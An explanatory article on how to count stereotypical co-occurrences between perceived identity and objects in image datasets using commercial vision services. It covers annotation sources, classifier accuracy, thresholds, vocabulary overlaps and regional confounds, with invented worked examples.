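# Measuring Stereotypical Co-occurrences in Image Datasets with Commercial Vision Services

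## What the method measures and where it came from

An image dataset is a collection of pictures that developers use to train or test computer vision and image-generation systems. The pictures can reflect stereotypes. For example, they may show women in kitchens more often than men, and men beside vehicles more often than women. One way to measure these patterns is to use software at every step. A classifier assigns each person a perceived identity, which is the social group, such as a gender, age band or ethnicity, that an observer would infer from appearance. This may differ from how the person identifies. A commercial labelling service, such as Google Cloud Vision or Amazon Rekognition, generates labels for the other things in the picture. The analyst then finds which combinations of identity and label occur more often than chance predicts.

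In a photograph of a woman standing beside a bicycle with a door behind her, a detector finds the woman and marks the region she occupies. An identity classifier then labels that region "female". The analyst also sends the whole picture to the labelling service, which returns a list of objects. Google Cloud's manual page *Detect multiple objects* gives an example of such a list for a photograph of a bicycle near a door, with no person among the results. The list contains a bicycle wheel with a score of 0.90, a bicycle (0.89), a second wheel (0.63), a picture frame (0.62), a tire (0.56) and a door (0.52). Each entry includes the corners of a box locating the object. The tire and the first wheel have identical boxes, so one region has produced two entries. If the woman were also in that picture, the analyst would add one to the tally for "perceived woman and bicycle", one for "perceived woman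 and door", and so on down the list.

Each of these pairs is a co-occurrence, the presence of two features in the same image. The woman need not be riding the bicycle or even touching it. The total count for a dataset means little until the analyst compares it with the base rates, which are how common women and bicycles each are in the dataset. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 pictures show perceived women and 500 show bicycles. If the two were unrelated, about 200 pictures (4,000 × 500 / 10,000) would show both. A count of 90 would mean that women and bicycles appear together less than half as often as chance predicts.

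*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines stereotypes as over-generalized beliefs about social groups that reproduce harmful social hierarchies. By this definition, that shortfall alone is not a stereotype. Someone has to connect it with a belief about the group, and the belief with the group's position in society. The harm at issue is representational, meaning that it affects how others think of a group and so lowers the standing of all its members, including those who don't appear in any photograph. Allocational harm, by contrast, deprives people of something, such as a job or a loan.

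Katzman and colleagues sort the existing ways of measuring fairness in image tagging into five families, and counting co-occurrences belongs to the one that compares how tags are distributed across social groups. The premise is that different distributions can be harmful even when every tag is correct, because they portray the groups differently. Katzman and colleagues object that researchers rarely connect premises like this one to a concrete harm. This seems fair, because a count can show that women appear with handbags more often than men do, but showing that this harms anyone requires an argument from outside the data.

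### From human annotations to machine labels

Counting came from research on language, where analysts look for gender bias in how often words appear together. Birhane and Prabhu (2020), in *Large image datasets*, applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes by what they show. They looked at the people who happen to appear in pictures of dog breeds and musical instruments, and used a mean gender value for each class from earlier work. The groups of breeds that people perceive as masculine skewed more strongly towards men.

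ImageNet's classes already supplied the object in each pair, and other datasets supplied both the object and the perceived gender. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023) compares how well models recognise objects in pictures of men and of women. For Visual Genome, it took both the objects and the perceived gender from the dataset's hand-annotated tags. For COCO, another hand-annotated dataset, it took the gender from words in captions that people had written. It kept only pictures with a single perceived gender and, for Visual Genome, only objects that occurred in at least 50 pictures for each gender group. Tools such as *REVISE* (2020) and Google's Know Your Data packaged similar analyses for wider use.

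Annotations of this quality take many hours of work. COCO's annotators first decided which categories of object each picture contained, then marked every instance, then traced outlines. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts the first stage at 20,000 worker hours. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin et al., 2014) reports about 10,000 more for marking instances, and over 22 hours for every 1,000 outlines, of which there were 2.5 million. Counting co-occurrences doesn't require the outlines. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports about 7,000 hours for the category stage alone, for 118,287 pictures, summed over the eight workers who looked at each one.

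Recent image models are trained on much larger datasets. LAION-400M, a public collection gathered from the web, holds about 400 million pictures, each paired with text from a web page. At COCO's rate, the category stage for LAION-400M would take about 24 million hours, or some 12,000 people working full time for a year. With one worker per picture instead of eight, it would still take about 3 million hours. Neither estimate includes the time needed to record who the people in the pictures appear to be.

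The accompanying text does not fill the gap, since it often describes the picture poorly. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, call the lack of demographic annotations in web-scale datasets "a major barrier" to understanding what role training data plays in model biases. They generated the annotations by machine for nearly 200 million detected people. Machine labels make counting co-occurrences practical, but the counts then depend on machine guesses about both the person and the object, whereas the older studies could rely on human judgement for one or both.

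### The SoUnD framework

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact specification of the machine-labelled count. The authors, all at Google Research, wrote it to help people plan how to examine a large unlabelled dataset. The name abbreviates "social representation in unstructured data", and the catalogue of analyses is organised around three questions. In the 2024 conference version, Díaz and colleagues note that human-labelled data is difficult to obtain at the scale on which developers now train general-purpose models.

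- Who is in the data? Analysts check whether people appear at all, for instance by detecting faces, and then look for signs of social identity, such as pronouns and dialect in text or skin tone and perceived age in pictures.
- What is in the data? This covers content that is sensitive whoever appears in it, such as sexual or violent imagery, and also provenance: which websites, countries and years the material came from.
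- How are the two associated? Here the analyst crosses an answer about people with an answer about content, and asks whether some groups appear with certain content more than others do.

Analyzing every combination would produce more results than anyone could read, so Díaz and colleagues advise starting with the general questions and moving to specific pairs as the purpose of the audit requires. They fill in a short form for each analysis. The form for perceived identity and the most frequent image features is paraphrased below.

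| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Count how often each perceived identity appears in the same picture as particular objects or further people |
| Analysis object | Inferred image signals |
| Effort | Low |
| Dependencies | An object classifier, for example the Google Cloud Vision API |
| Output | The perceived identity features, with the top co-occurrences for each |
| Action | Flag associations that are stereotypical, and consider rebalancing those that prove harmful when a model is evaluated |

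An analysis of "inferred image signals" uses a classifier's output rather than the image itself. Díaz and colleagues record whether each analysis uses such signals, because anything that depends on a predictive model can be affected by that model's biases. They add that few analyses in the framework use image data directly.

The "low" effort rating is an estimate of time and cost with current tools, and does not measure accuracy. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates lean towards English-language and Western data, and that the work is likely to be harder elsewhere, partly because somebody has to decide which groups matter there. The rating also seems inconsistent with the list of dependencies, which names only an object classifier, although identities must be assigned before the task can begin. The same catalogue's entry for the share of pictures that depict each social group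 does list perceived identity classifiers as a requirement.

The omission matters because Díaz and colleagues are most cautious about identity. Their list of example tools names a Google product for detecting faces, for locating objects such as the bicycle, and for spotting sexual or violent imagery, but it names none for social identity, such as whether a person is a woman. Instead, they cite published audits that found "important limitations" in systems that classify gender and age from images, and they encourage analysts to interpret results with the particular use in mind.

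The output is a list of "top" co-occurrences, but the entry doesn't specify how to rank them. Ranking by raw count would put things that are common throughout the dataset at the top of every group's list, so the analyst needs to compare the counts with base rates. The recommended action is to flag the association first, then consider rebalancing the data if evaluations of a model show harm. Rebalancing comes second because Díaz and colleagues regard the downstream effects of filtering and rebalancing as largely an open question. In one of their examples, they observe that removing unflattering material about older people would leave even less material about them.

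Díaz and colleagues specify the analysis in the table but don't demonstrate it in any of their worked examples. The 2023 version examines terms for old age in C4, a large collection of web text, and terms for queer identities in LAION-400M. The conference version adds an example on gender in C4. The LAION-400M example is the closest match because it pairs identity with an automated judgement about the picture, but the identity comes from words in the accompanying text, and the judgement is whether the picture is sexual. Evidence on how well the procedure works has to come from other studies.

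Evaluators recognise co-occurrence analysis as a way to measure bias. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) includes methods for calculating correlations and co-occurrences among the popular evaluations of bias, and treats training data as one of the things to evaluate. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used that taxonomy in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* to map what evaluators publish. They reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, and they also name "co-occurrence analyses" among the common evaluations of bias. They did not count how many of their sources contain one, on images or on anything else. But 125 of the 186 release reports had no evaluation of bias of any kind, so there is little sign that developers routinely publish co-occurrence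 analyses.

### Dataset, labelling service and trained model

If an analyst follows the entry and finds that perceived women rarely appear with bicycles, that count alone does not show that the dataset is stereotyped or that a model trained on it will be. Drawing either conclusion from the count would confuse three separate questions.

Whether the dataset is stereotyped depends on what its pictures show. If women appear beside bicycles less often than their share of the pictures would predict, the dataset is skewed, whether or not any software detects it. People could check by looking at a sample of the pictures.

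A labelling service is itself a trained model, and it may have learned from its own training data the associations that the analyst is trying to find in someone else's. Katzman and colleagues cite research in which image tagging systems tended to give men tags about professions and women tags about appearance. Solaiman and colleagues make the general point that tools for identifying bias, including image captioning, can introduce biases of their own. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of women with bicycles and 100 of men with bicycles. If the service reports the bicycle in 90 of the men's pictures and 60 of the women's, the count will show a male skew that the pictures do not have. The identity classifier can also distort the count if it too readily classifies people on bicycles as men, because some of the women with bicycles will then be counted as men.

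Finding out whether a model trained on the dataset is stereotyped requires testing the model, for example by asking an image generator for pictures of cyclists and seeing who appears in them. The data is one influence on the result. Solaiman and colleagues list others that researchers have found to amplify bias, including choices about optimisation and the compression of finished models. Girrbach and colleagues note that the link between data and model had largely been assumed rather than measured. They measured it for gender in two families of models trained on LAION-400M, and found that a simple linear fit on co-occurrences in the data predicted 60–70% of the models' bias, a strong relation that still leaves a good part of the bias unpredicted.

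## Assigning a perceived identity to each person

Before an analyst can count women with bicycles, the software has to find the people in each picture, discard anyone it cannot classify, assign a perceived identity to the rest, and combine those identities into a label for the whole picture. Each step can lose people or put them in the wrong group, and the share of people lost sometimes differs between men and women.

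### Finding the people

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues created PHASE by labeling people in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures from the web. They first ran YOLOv5, an object detector, and kept "person" boxes with a confidence score above 0.35 and an area above 5,000 pixels (about 71 by 71). Many of these boxes were still faulty, so they checked them by hand and removed any that contained no person or several people, or that did not show a photograph. Of the 22,815 pictures they checked, 18,889 passed. An audit of millions of pictures can't repeat this manual check, so its count would include pictures like the one in six that failed here.

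Garcia and colleagues then cropped each box and showed annotators only the crop when asking about age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity. Cropping hides most of the surroundings, so an annotator or classifier is less likely to guess "man" because there is a motorcycle beside the person.

Commercial services usually assign gender to faces, so an analyst who relies on one needs to detect each person's face as well as their body. According to AWS's *DetectFaces*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud computing business, Rekognition returns the 100 largest faces in a picture. It works best on frontal faces and may miss those that are turned away or partly covered. A person detector can find a woman cycling away from the camera, but a face detector will probably miss her. If a man beside her is looking back at the camera, the analyst will count only a man with a bicycle.

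A size limit in pixels can accept a person in a large copy of a photograph and reject the same person in a small copy, because 5,000 pixels cover 1.6% of a 640 × 480 picture but only 0.35% of a 1600 × 900 one. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* give a relative limit instead: the smallest face should measure at least 5% of the picture's shorter side. Either kind of limit can remove one group more than another. In COCO, *REVISE* found that people labelled male filled 27% of the picture on average, against 14% for people labelled female, and that people with darker skin tended to appear smaller. Garcia and colleagues found no large gender difference in size in their web pictures, but people with lighter skin again took up more space. The size filter normally runs before the classifier, so the analyst doesn't learn which groups it removed.

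Human annotators can miss people too. In Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures, annotators drew boxes only for labels that an image classifier had proposed and a person had confirmed. Where both a general and a specific label applied, they boxed only the specific one. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of people left without boxes as a result. One picture had the confirmed labels "person", "woman" and "suit", so annotators boxed the woman and the suits but not the men wearing them. Boxes are also missing for the groom in a wedding picture, although the bride is boxed, and for a woman in uniform in a military picture.

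Because these omissions follow stereotypes, they distort a co-occurrence count more than random omissions would. An analyst using the original boxes would find too few men at weddings and too few women in uniform. Schumann and colleagues also observed that boxes were more likely to be missing from pictures with boxes for "woman" or "girl" than from those with "man" or "boy". They suggest this may be because people call women of any age girls. For their replacement annotations, called MIAP, annotators first boxed everyone as a "person" and then recorded perceived gender presentation and age range.

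### From labelled people to labelled pictures

A picture with one person in it takes that person's label. For a picture with several people, the analyst needs a rule for combining their labels. Garcia and colleagues label a picture "woman" only if every annotated person in it is a woman, and they leave out pictures that contain more than one class. They add that other rules may suit other evaluations. Under a rule like theirs, a picture is one group only, mixed, or unclear. It is unclear if the classifier or the annotators could not settle on a label for someone in it.

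The choice of rule can change the result a good deal. Take 100 invented pictures, 28 of which show a bicycle:

| People in the picture | Pictures | With a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Only perceived men | 40 | 10 |
| Only perceived women | 30 | 3 |
| Both | 20 | 10 |
| A perceived woman and someone unclear | 10 | 5 |

Three reasonable rules give three different comparisons:

| Rule | Pictures used | Men's pictures with a bicycle | Women's pictures with a bicycle |
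|---|---|---|---|
| One group only; drop the picture if anyone is unclear | 70 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| One group only; ignore unclear people | 80 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Count the picture for every group present | 100 | 20 of 60 (33%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

In this example, bicycles are two and a half times as common in men's pictures as in women's under the strictest rule, but the gap almost disappears under the most inclusive rule. The pictures and labels are the same under both rules. The gap changes because the rules differ in how they count mixed groups, where women are often near a bicycle.

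Which of the three rules is best depends on the question. The strict rule suits questions about how pictures portray women on their own, and the inclusive rule suits questions about what appears near women at all. The strict rule discards every picture of a man and a woman together, so it cannot show whether women appear mainly with men. This is a drawback for the analysis that Díaz and colleagues specified, which also covers the "further people" in a picture. Another option is to count people instead of pictures, but then one photograph of a women's cycling team adds six or eight to the tally. An audit is hard to compare with others unless it reports its rule and how many pictures the rule dropped.

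### Captions and annotators as sources of identity

The easiest way to get identity labels is from captions. Under the usual COCO rule, a picture counts as male if at least one caption contains "man" and none mentions "woman", and the reverse for female. This labels the whole picture without detecting people or rolling up their individual labels. But it hides the roll-up the caption writer did mentally in choosing whom to mention. If the captions mention a man on a bicycle and ignore the women on the pavement behind him, the picture counts as male.

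*REVISE* includes a test of how people assign gender when they have little to go on. It selects people who occupy fewer than 1,000 pixels or whose faces Rekognition could not find, and treats their gender as unlikely to be identifiable. Among the COCO pictures with such a person and a gender label, 77% were labelled male. In a random subset of 100,000 Open Images pictures, the figure was 69%. Male labels were 4.5 times as common as female ones in outdoor transport scenes and 2.9 times in sports fields and parks, but only 1.2 times in shopping and dining scenes. *REVISE* concludes that annotators default to male and take cues from the scene.

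The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but incomplete, because these people's actual gender is unknown. Garcia and colleagues cite later hand annotations in which 47.4% of COCO's people were men and 23.7% women, which makes men two-thirds of those with a gender label. So 77% is 27 points above an even split, but only about ten points above what the dataset's composition would predict. The variation between scenes could also partly reflect who was actually there. And a missing face doesn't always make gender unidentifiable, since hair and clothes may show it from behind. Still, when a person gives no cue, any label has to come from something else, most obviously the scene, which is a problem for a co-occurrence count. *REVISE* recommends removing gender labels from such people, which in a roll-up means treating them as unclear.

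Three sets of human annotations made for fairness research avoid some of these problems. *FACET*, by Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, describes the most detailed set, which covers people in 52 categories such as guitarist and doctor.

| Annotations | Size | Gender | Age | Skin tone and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAP, by Schumann and colleagues | 454,000 people in 100,000 pictures | Perceived gender presentation | Perceived age range | Neither |
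| FACET, by Gustafson and colleagues | 50,000 people in 32,000 pictures | More stereotypically female, more stereotypically male, or outside the binary | Under 25, 25–65, over 65 | Ten skin tones; no race or ethnicity |
| PHASE, by Garcia and colleagues | 35,347 people in 18,889 pictures | Man or woman | Five bands from baby to senior | Six skin types; eight ethnic groups |

Annotators could mark an attribute as "cannot be determined" in FACET and answer "unsure" in PHASE. This gives the analyst an "unclear" category instead of forced guesses.

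PHASE also shows how far people agree, because three workers labelled each person. All three gave the same gender for 92.5% of people, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much weaker on age (48.8% unanimous, kappa 0.44), ethnicity (50.9%, 0.41) and skin type (27.1%, 0.24). Merging the six skin types into lighter and darker raised unanimous agreement to 80% and kappa to 0.59. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that even the ethnicity figure may overstate how far people in general agree, because 62 of their 84 workers were from the United States and people from similar backgrounds may share the same assumptions. A count of objects by perceived gender therefore relies on much more consistent labels than a count by perceived ethnicity.

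Human annotation on this scale cannot cover a web dataset, but an analyst can use it to test a classifier before running the classifier on millions of pictures. Training a classifier on such annotations may not be allowed. Gustafson and colleagues prohibit any training on FACET. Schumann and colleagues say they do not condone building gender or age classifiers from MIAP, because they think the risks of such classifiers outside fairness research outweigh the benefits.

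### What commercial services still return

For large datasets, identity labels have to come from software, and fewer commercial services now supply them. In 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" in its Cloud Vision service with neutral ones such as "person". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes Google's explanation that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". An analyst who uses Cloud Vision to label objects therefore needs another source for perceived gender.

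Microsoft later announced that it would retire the parts of its Face service that infer gender, age, emotion, hair and makeup. It stopped offering them to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023. The Independent's *Microsoft retires controversial AI that can guess your emotions* reports the company's concern that the technology could expose people to "stereotyping, discrimination, or unfair denial of services". Microsoft kept face detection, which shows where a face is.

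In September 2026, AWS's *FaceDetail* still listed a predicted gender and an estimated age range among the attributes that Amazon Rekognition returns for each face. *FaceDetail* has no field for race or ethnicity, so researchers cannot count people by ethnic group with Rekognition alone.

AWS describes the gender output as a binary prediction based on physical appearance and tells customers not to use it to determine anyone's gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the software might classify as female. AWS considers the prediction best suited to aggregate statistics that don't identify individuals, such as the shares of men and women among a social network's users. It advises against using the prediction for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services.

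Counting co-occurrences is an aggregate use, so it seems to fall within this guidance, but it is more demanding than AWS's example. An estimate of the overall share of women can be right because women mislabeled as men offset men mislabeled as women. These errors might not cancel within the smaller groups that the audit compares, such as people standing next to motorcycles.

### How accurate the gender labels are

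The best-known early test is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) ran services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of about 1,200 parliamentarians. Annotators had labelled each person's gender and skin type. The services made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A 2019 follow-up included Amazon. ITPro's *MIT research finds ethnic and gender bias in Amazon Rekognition* reports that Rekognition classified darker-skinned women as men 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft's service. Amazon disputed the result. According to VentureBeat, Amazon said that an updated version showed "no difference" in gender accuracy across ethnicities, and complained that the researchers had not made clear which confidence threshold they used.

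Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, examined ten services and tested five of them on 2,450 faces from Instagram, using the gender terms that people had applied to themselves. The face classifiers did consistently worse on transgender people than on others, and none could return a non-binary gender. Scheuerman and colleagues compared the software's output with how people identify, whereas *Gender Shades* compared it with what annotators perceived. An audit of stereotypes in pictures concerns what viewers perceive, so the *Gender Shades* standard is closer to what it needs, although a classifier that matched viewers perfectly could still misgender many of the people in the photographs.

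More recent tests mostly report high accuracy for gender, with some gaps between groups:

- *New Job, New Gender?* (2024) checked Face++ on 54 face photographs with ten student annotators, who found no gender errors. The annotators saw the software's answer and judged whether it was acceptable, which makes agreement more likely. With 54 pictures, a perfect score is also compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.
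- *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) checked Rekognition on a benchmark of face photographs, with one annotator labelling 50 images for each gender and age group. It found a false positive rate of zero for men in every racial category and only small differences overall, with slight signs of a problem for some groups of women.
- *My Kind of Woman* (2024) sorted its test images by attractiveness. Rekognition's precision for women was 100% in the attractive group and 88.96% in the unattractive group, and the drop was sharper for unattractive Asian women.

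*New Job, New Gender?* and *Towards Fair Face Verification* both use pictures from datasets built for face research, where the face is usually the main subject. It would be a mistake to apply accuracy figures from portraits to photographs of people cooking or mending cars.

Researchers still use Rekognition to audit image search. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025), in *Invisible in Search?*, used it to assign gender and age to people in 4,381 Google results for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims", collected from 35 locations in local languages. They acknowledge that such software can be biased, but cite Ulloa and colleagues (2024) as showing that Rekognition performs comparably to human coders at counting people and identifying their gender. This validation is relevant because it compares the software with human perception, but it doesn't establish how well the software works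 on historical photographs of prisoners, which are unlike most modern pictures. The researchers did test a different model, which classified pictures by whether they showed an atrocity, against hand labels for their own material.

Their results also suggest that a confidence threshold can change who is counted. In their statistical model, the more confident Rekognition was about a person's gender, the less likely that person was to be classified as a woman (odds ratio 0.22), so discarding low-confidence labels from these pictures would probably remove more women than men. A higher threshold may also make the remaining labels more accurate. An analyst can check for both effects by hand-labelling a random sample of the dataset's own pictures, including those the threshold would remove.

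### Objections to the labels

Critics of these classifiers object to more than their error rates. Scheuerman and colleagues review work arguing that binary gender classification reinforces the marginalisation of transgender and non-binary people. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, draw on a wider literature which holds that sorting people into any fixed categories imposes an outside view of who they are. Google's stated reason for removing its gender labels goes further, because it rules out inferring gender from appearance however accurate the classifier is.

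Software that returns only "male" or "female" will put every non-binary person into one of those groups. If non-binary people are a small share of the dataset, this will barely change the totals for men and women. But the audit can't measure how the dataset portrays non-binary people, so it could miss stereotypes about them even when it finds none about men or women. FACET's third category at least lets annotators record people whose presentation falls outside the binary.

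Unstable racial categories are a bigger problem for the counts. All three PHASE workers agreed on ethnicity for only about half the people they saw, so a different group of workers, or a classifier trained on their answers, could produce noticeably different counts. Gustafson and colleagues left race out of FACET partly because they do not consider it visually salient. They recorded skin tone instead, and warn against using it as a substitute for race. An analyst who follows them can report that people with darker skin appear more often with certain objects, but not that Black or South Asian people do.

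The objection to inferring identity from appearance is weaker when applied to the count itself. A stereotype in a picture depends on what viewers take the person to be, so perceived gender is the relevant variable, provided the analyst never presents it as anything else. The objection is much stronger when it concerns the people in the photographs, who haven't agreed to be classified and can be hurt by a wrong label. Gustafson and colleagues cite evidence that racial misclassification causes emotional distress. Most of this harm depends on a label staying attached to an identifiable person. AWS states that its face detection operation stores no data, but the analyst may well store the labels in a spreadsheet. The analyst can reduce the risk by keeping the totals and deleting the individual labels once the checks are finished, though this makes the count harder for others to verify.

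## What a vision service reports about objects and other people

Once each picture has a perceived identity, the analyst has half of every pair. The other half, the bicycle or the second person, comes from the labelling service. The analyst sends a picture and names the features, or kinds of analysis, that the service should run. The service sends back a structured text file called a response. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* sets out the layout of this file, which holds a separate list for each feature. Three of the lists matter for counting co-occurrences:

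| List | What each entry contains | Location in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Image labels | A word, an identifier, a score from 0 to 1 and a measure of relevance | None |
| Localised objects | A name, an identifier and a score from 0 to 1 | Always a box |
| Faces | The angle of the head, the positions of features such as the eyes, and the likelihood of four emotions and of headwear | A box |

A sample Google Cloud response for a street scene contains five image labels: street (0.87), snapshot (0.85), town (0.85), night (0.80) and alley (0.71). "Snapshot" describes the photograph and "night" the time of day, so anyone counting objects needs to remove some labels first.

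The relevance measure, which Google calls topicality, looks useful for an audit, but in older responses it probably adds no information beyond the score. In Google's example, a picture of the Eiffel Tower and a picture of a distant towering building may be equally certain to contain a tower, but "tower" is more relevant to the first. A filter on topicality might therefore separate a bicycle that a woman is riding from one far behind her. In the street sample, the topicality of every label equals its score to the last digit. Google Cloud announced in its *Vision release notes* in August 2024 that the field "is now populated correctly".

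A missing list can mean that the request failed. According to Google Cloud, a list is present only if the feature ran successfully, and a response can contain an error message alongside valid results. A program that treats every missing list as "no objects" will record some failed requests as pictures without objects.

### Image labels and localised objects

Suppose a woman stands beside a rack of six bicycles. The image label "bicycle" means only that the picture contains at least one, while the list of localised objects can have up to six bicycle entries. An analyst counting pictures should therefore count those entries as one, or a few photographs of bicycle racks could dominate the result.

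Even after that step, one list can include a bicycle when the other does not. Microsoft Azure's *Object detection* states that there is "no formal relationship" between the service's vocabularies for image labels and localised objects. Labels can include words such as "indoor" that can't be marked with a box. Google updates the models behind the two lists separately. It announced a new object model in December 2023 and a new label model in August 2024.

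Amazon puts both kinds of result in one list. According to AWS, a Rekognition label comes with boxes only if it names a common object. Other labels have an empty set of boxes, which a program could misread as a count of zero. For example, in a question on Amazon's support forum, *rekognition detectlabels face label missing instances*, a user reported that Rekognition returned the label "Face" with 99% confidence but no box, although another Rekognition operation found faces in the same picture.

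Counting the other people in an image requires boxes, because the woman alone is enough to produce the label "person". The analyst has to find the "person" box that covers the woman already identified, remove it, and count any remaining boxes as other people. To report that women appear with men, rather than just with other people, the analyst must also run the identity classifier on each remaining person. Face records can also be used to count people, but they will miss companions who have turned away.

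### Thresholds and limits

The confidence threshold can change which objects are reported for a single picture. Google's photograph of a bicycle near a door produced six localised objects. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all six, 0.6 removes the door and the tire, and 0.7 leaves only the bicycle and one of its wheels.

The threshold also has no common meaning across services. Google Cloud describes its number only as an "overall score", without promising that labels scored 0.6 are correct 60% of the time. Amazon uses percentages, and an older version of its manual gives a default threshold of 55%. Thresholds of 0.55 on Google Cloud and 55% on Amazon would look the same, but one service might still return labels on much weaker evidence than the other.

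Services can also limit how many results they return. Google Cloud returns at most ten per feature unless the request specifies another number. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, sent 597 studio portraits to six services and printed the results for three of the portraits. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019), in *Social B(eye)as*, printed the results for a fourth. Google's list for each of the four portraits has exactly ten labels, nearly all of them parts of the face and head, such as "eyebrow", "chin" and "jaw". The limit probably cut these lists short. None of them includes "person" or "shirt", but either label could have ranked below the top ten.

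An audit of everyday photographs could have the same problem. In a close-up of a woman holding a spanner, facial features could fill the list and leave out the spanner. If one group appears in close-up more often than another, the limit will remove more objects from the results for that group's pictures. Raising the limit costs nothing extra, because Google charges for each type of analysis it runs on a picture.

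### Overlapping words and a fixed vocabulary

One object can produce several labels. AWS explains that when Rekognition detects a car, the response contains "Car", its parent "Vehicle" and its grandparent "Transportation" as three separate labels. For each of the three women in the examples from Kyriakou and colleagues, Rekognition returned "human", "people" and "person", so adding up these labels would count each woman three times.

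Google's labels overlap less predictably. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, has run the Vision service on nearly half a billion news pictures. Its *Peering Into The Visual Landscape Of Half A Billion News Images* lists the labels for pictures from April 2018 that Google's filter flagged as probably violent. "Person" appears 58,050 times, "head" 40,932 times and "people" 30,771 times. The number of pictures labeled "person" or "people" could be anywhere from 58,050 to 88,821, depending on how often the two labels appear together. To find the exact number, an analyst has to check the labels on each picture.

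The usual remedy is to group words into categories before counting and to count each picture once per category. Google's identifiers link translations of the same word, but not synonyms or the names of an object's parts. In the bicycle photograph, "tire" and "bicycle wheel" have different identifiers, although their boxes are identical. Somebody also has to decide whether "vehicle" includes bicycles, and whether an oven and a corkscrew both belong under "kitchen equipment". Broad categories make rare objects easier to count, but they can hide a stereotype about only one of the objects.

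A service's vocabulary also limits what it can report. In 2017 Google said its label feature recognised more than 10,000 things, and GDELT's results include a label as specific as "Toyota Land Cruiser". But Kyriakou and colleagues note that many services do not disclose their full list of words. If "pram" never appears in the results, the dataset may have no prams, or the service may have no word for them, call them "baby carriage", or score them below the threshold.

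A vision service can miss an object, so a missing label does not show that the object is absent. Suppose the service returns "bicycle" for 90 of 4,000 pictures of perceived women. An analyst can report that the service found a bicycle in 90 pictures, but cannot conclude that the other 3,910 contain no bicycles. A quick check is to send the service a few dozen pictures known to show the object. If it never returns the expected word, a count of zero in the dataset is meaningless. If it does return the word, the analyst still needs a larger sample to estimate how often it misses the object.

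### The same pictures sent to different services

Kyriakou and colleagues chose pictures that should have been easy to describe, because everyone wore the same grey T-shirt, had a neutral expression and posed in the same way. Yet Amazon used only 32 different tags for the whole set and Google 48, while Clarifai, a company that specialises in computer vision, used 95.

Some of the differences were plain errors. Microsoft's service returned "necktie" and "suit" for all three women in the examples, and Imagga's returned "beard" for two of them. For the woman in *Social B(eye)as*, Microsoft's tags included "donut". In an audit, each of these tags would count as a co-occurrence between a perceived woman and something not in the picture.

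To compare the services, Kyriakou and colleagues sorted the tags into 16 themes, such as clothing, hair and emotion. For each portrait, they measured the distance between two services' mixes of themes, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no themes in common. The average distance was 0.05 between Amazon and Google, but 0.69 between Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google may still return different kinds of tags, because a single theme covers bodies and people and includes both "human" and "skin". Two services can therefore have the same mix of themes when only one of them returns a word for a person.

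Tests on studio portraits reveal little about how services describe streets and kitchens. In *Do you see what I see?*, Berg and Nelimarkka (2023) compared Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eight datasets of professional and user-made pictures, and again found that the services disagreed on the most suitable labels. To allow for differences in wording, they used a language model's numerical representations of words to measure how close two labels are in meaning, as they explain in *Is the World Different Depending on Whose AI Is Looking at It?* "Cat" and "tiger" count as a near match, while "cat" and "car" do not. Even when near matches counted as agreement, the services differed across subjects and levels of picture quality.

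Berg and Nelimarkka recommend that researchers who want to count things run several services and drop any label whose agreement score falls below a threshold. This should remove the neckties and the doughnut, since other services are unlikely to repeat them. In an audit of stereotypes, however, it also removes correct labels for things that only one service has a word for, and it cannot catch errors that the services share. It is safer to run the whole count separately with each service. An association that appears with only one service may well come from that service, while one that appears with all of them is more credible, although they could still all make the same error.

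### Country and income

Commercial vision services are likely to be less accurate on pictures from some parts of the world than others, particularly pictures of household objects. Díaz and colleagues cite research which found that image classifiers trained mainly on pictures from western countries are less accurate on pictures from elsewhere. Commercial services keep most details of their models private, so an outsider can't easily check whether their training data have the same skew. A service that has learned "stove" from fitted kitchens may not recognise a clay hearth or a single gas burner on the floor. Such differences in equipment follow income as well as country, so the service could also do worse in poor homes than in rich homes in the same city.

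This matters most for comparisons between ethnic groups, because ethnicity and place are often correlated in a dataset. In the invented example below, 20% of each group's pictures contain a stove in both regions. The service finds 90% of the stoves in region A but only 60% in region B.

| | Pictures in region A | Pictures in region B | Stoves present | Stoves reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 900 | 100 | 200 | 174 |
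| Group 2 | 300 | 700 | 200 | 138 |

The audit would find stoves in 17.4% of the first group's pictures and 13.8% of the second group's. This difference comes entirely from where people took the photographs, because the service treats both groups alike within each region. A reader might mistake the gap for evidence that the dataset associates the first group with cooking.

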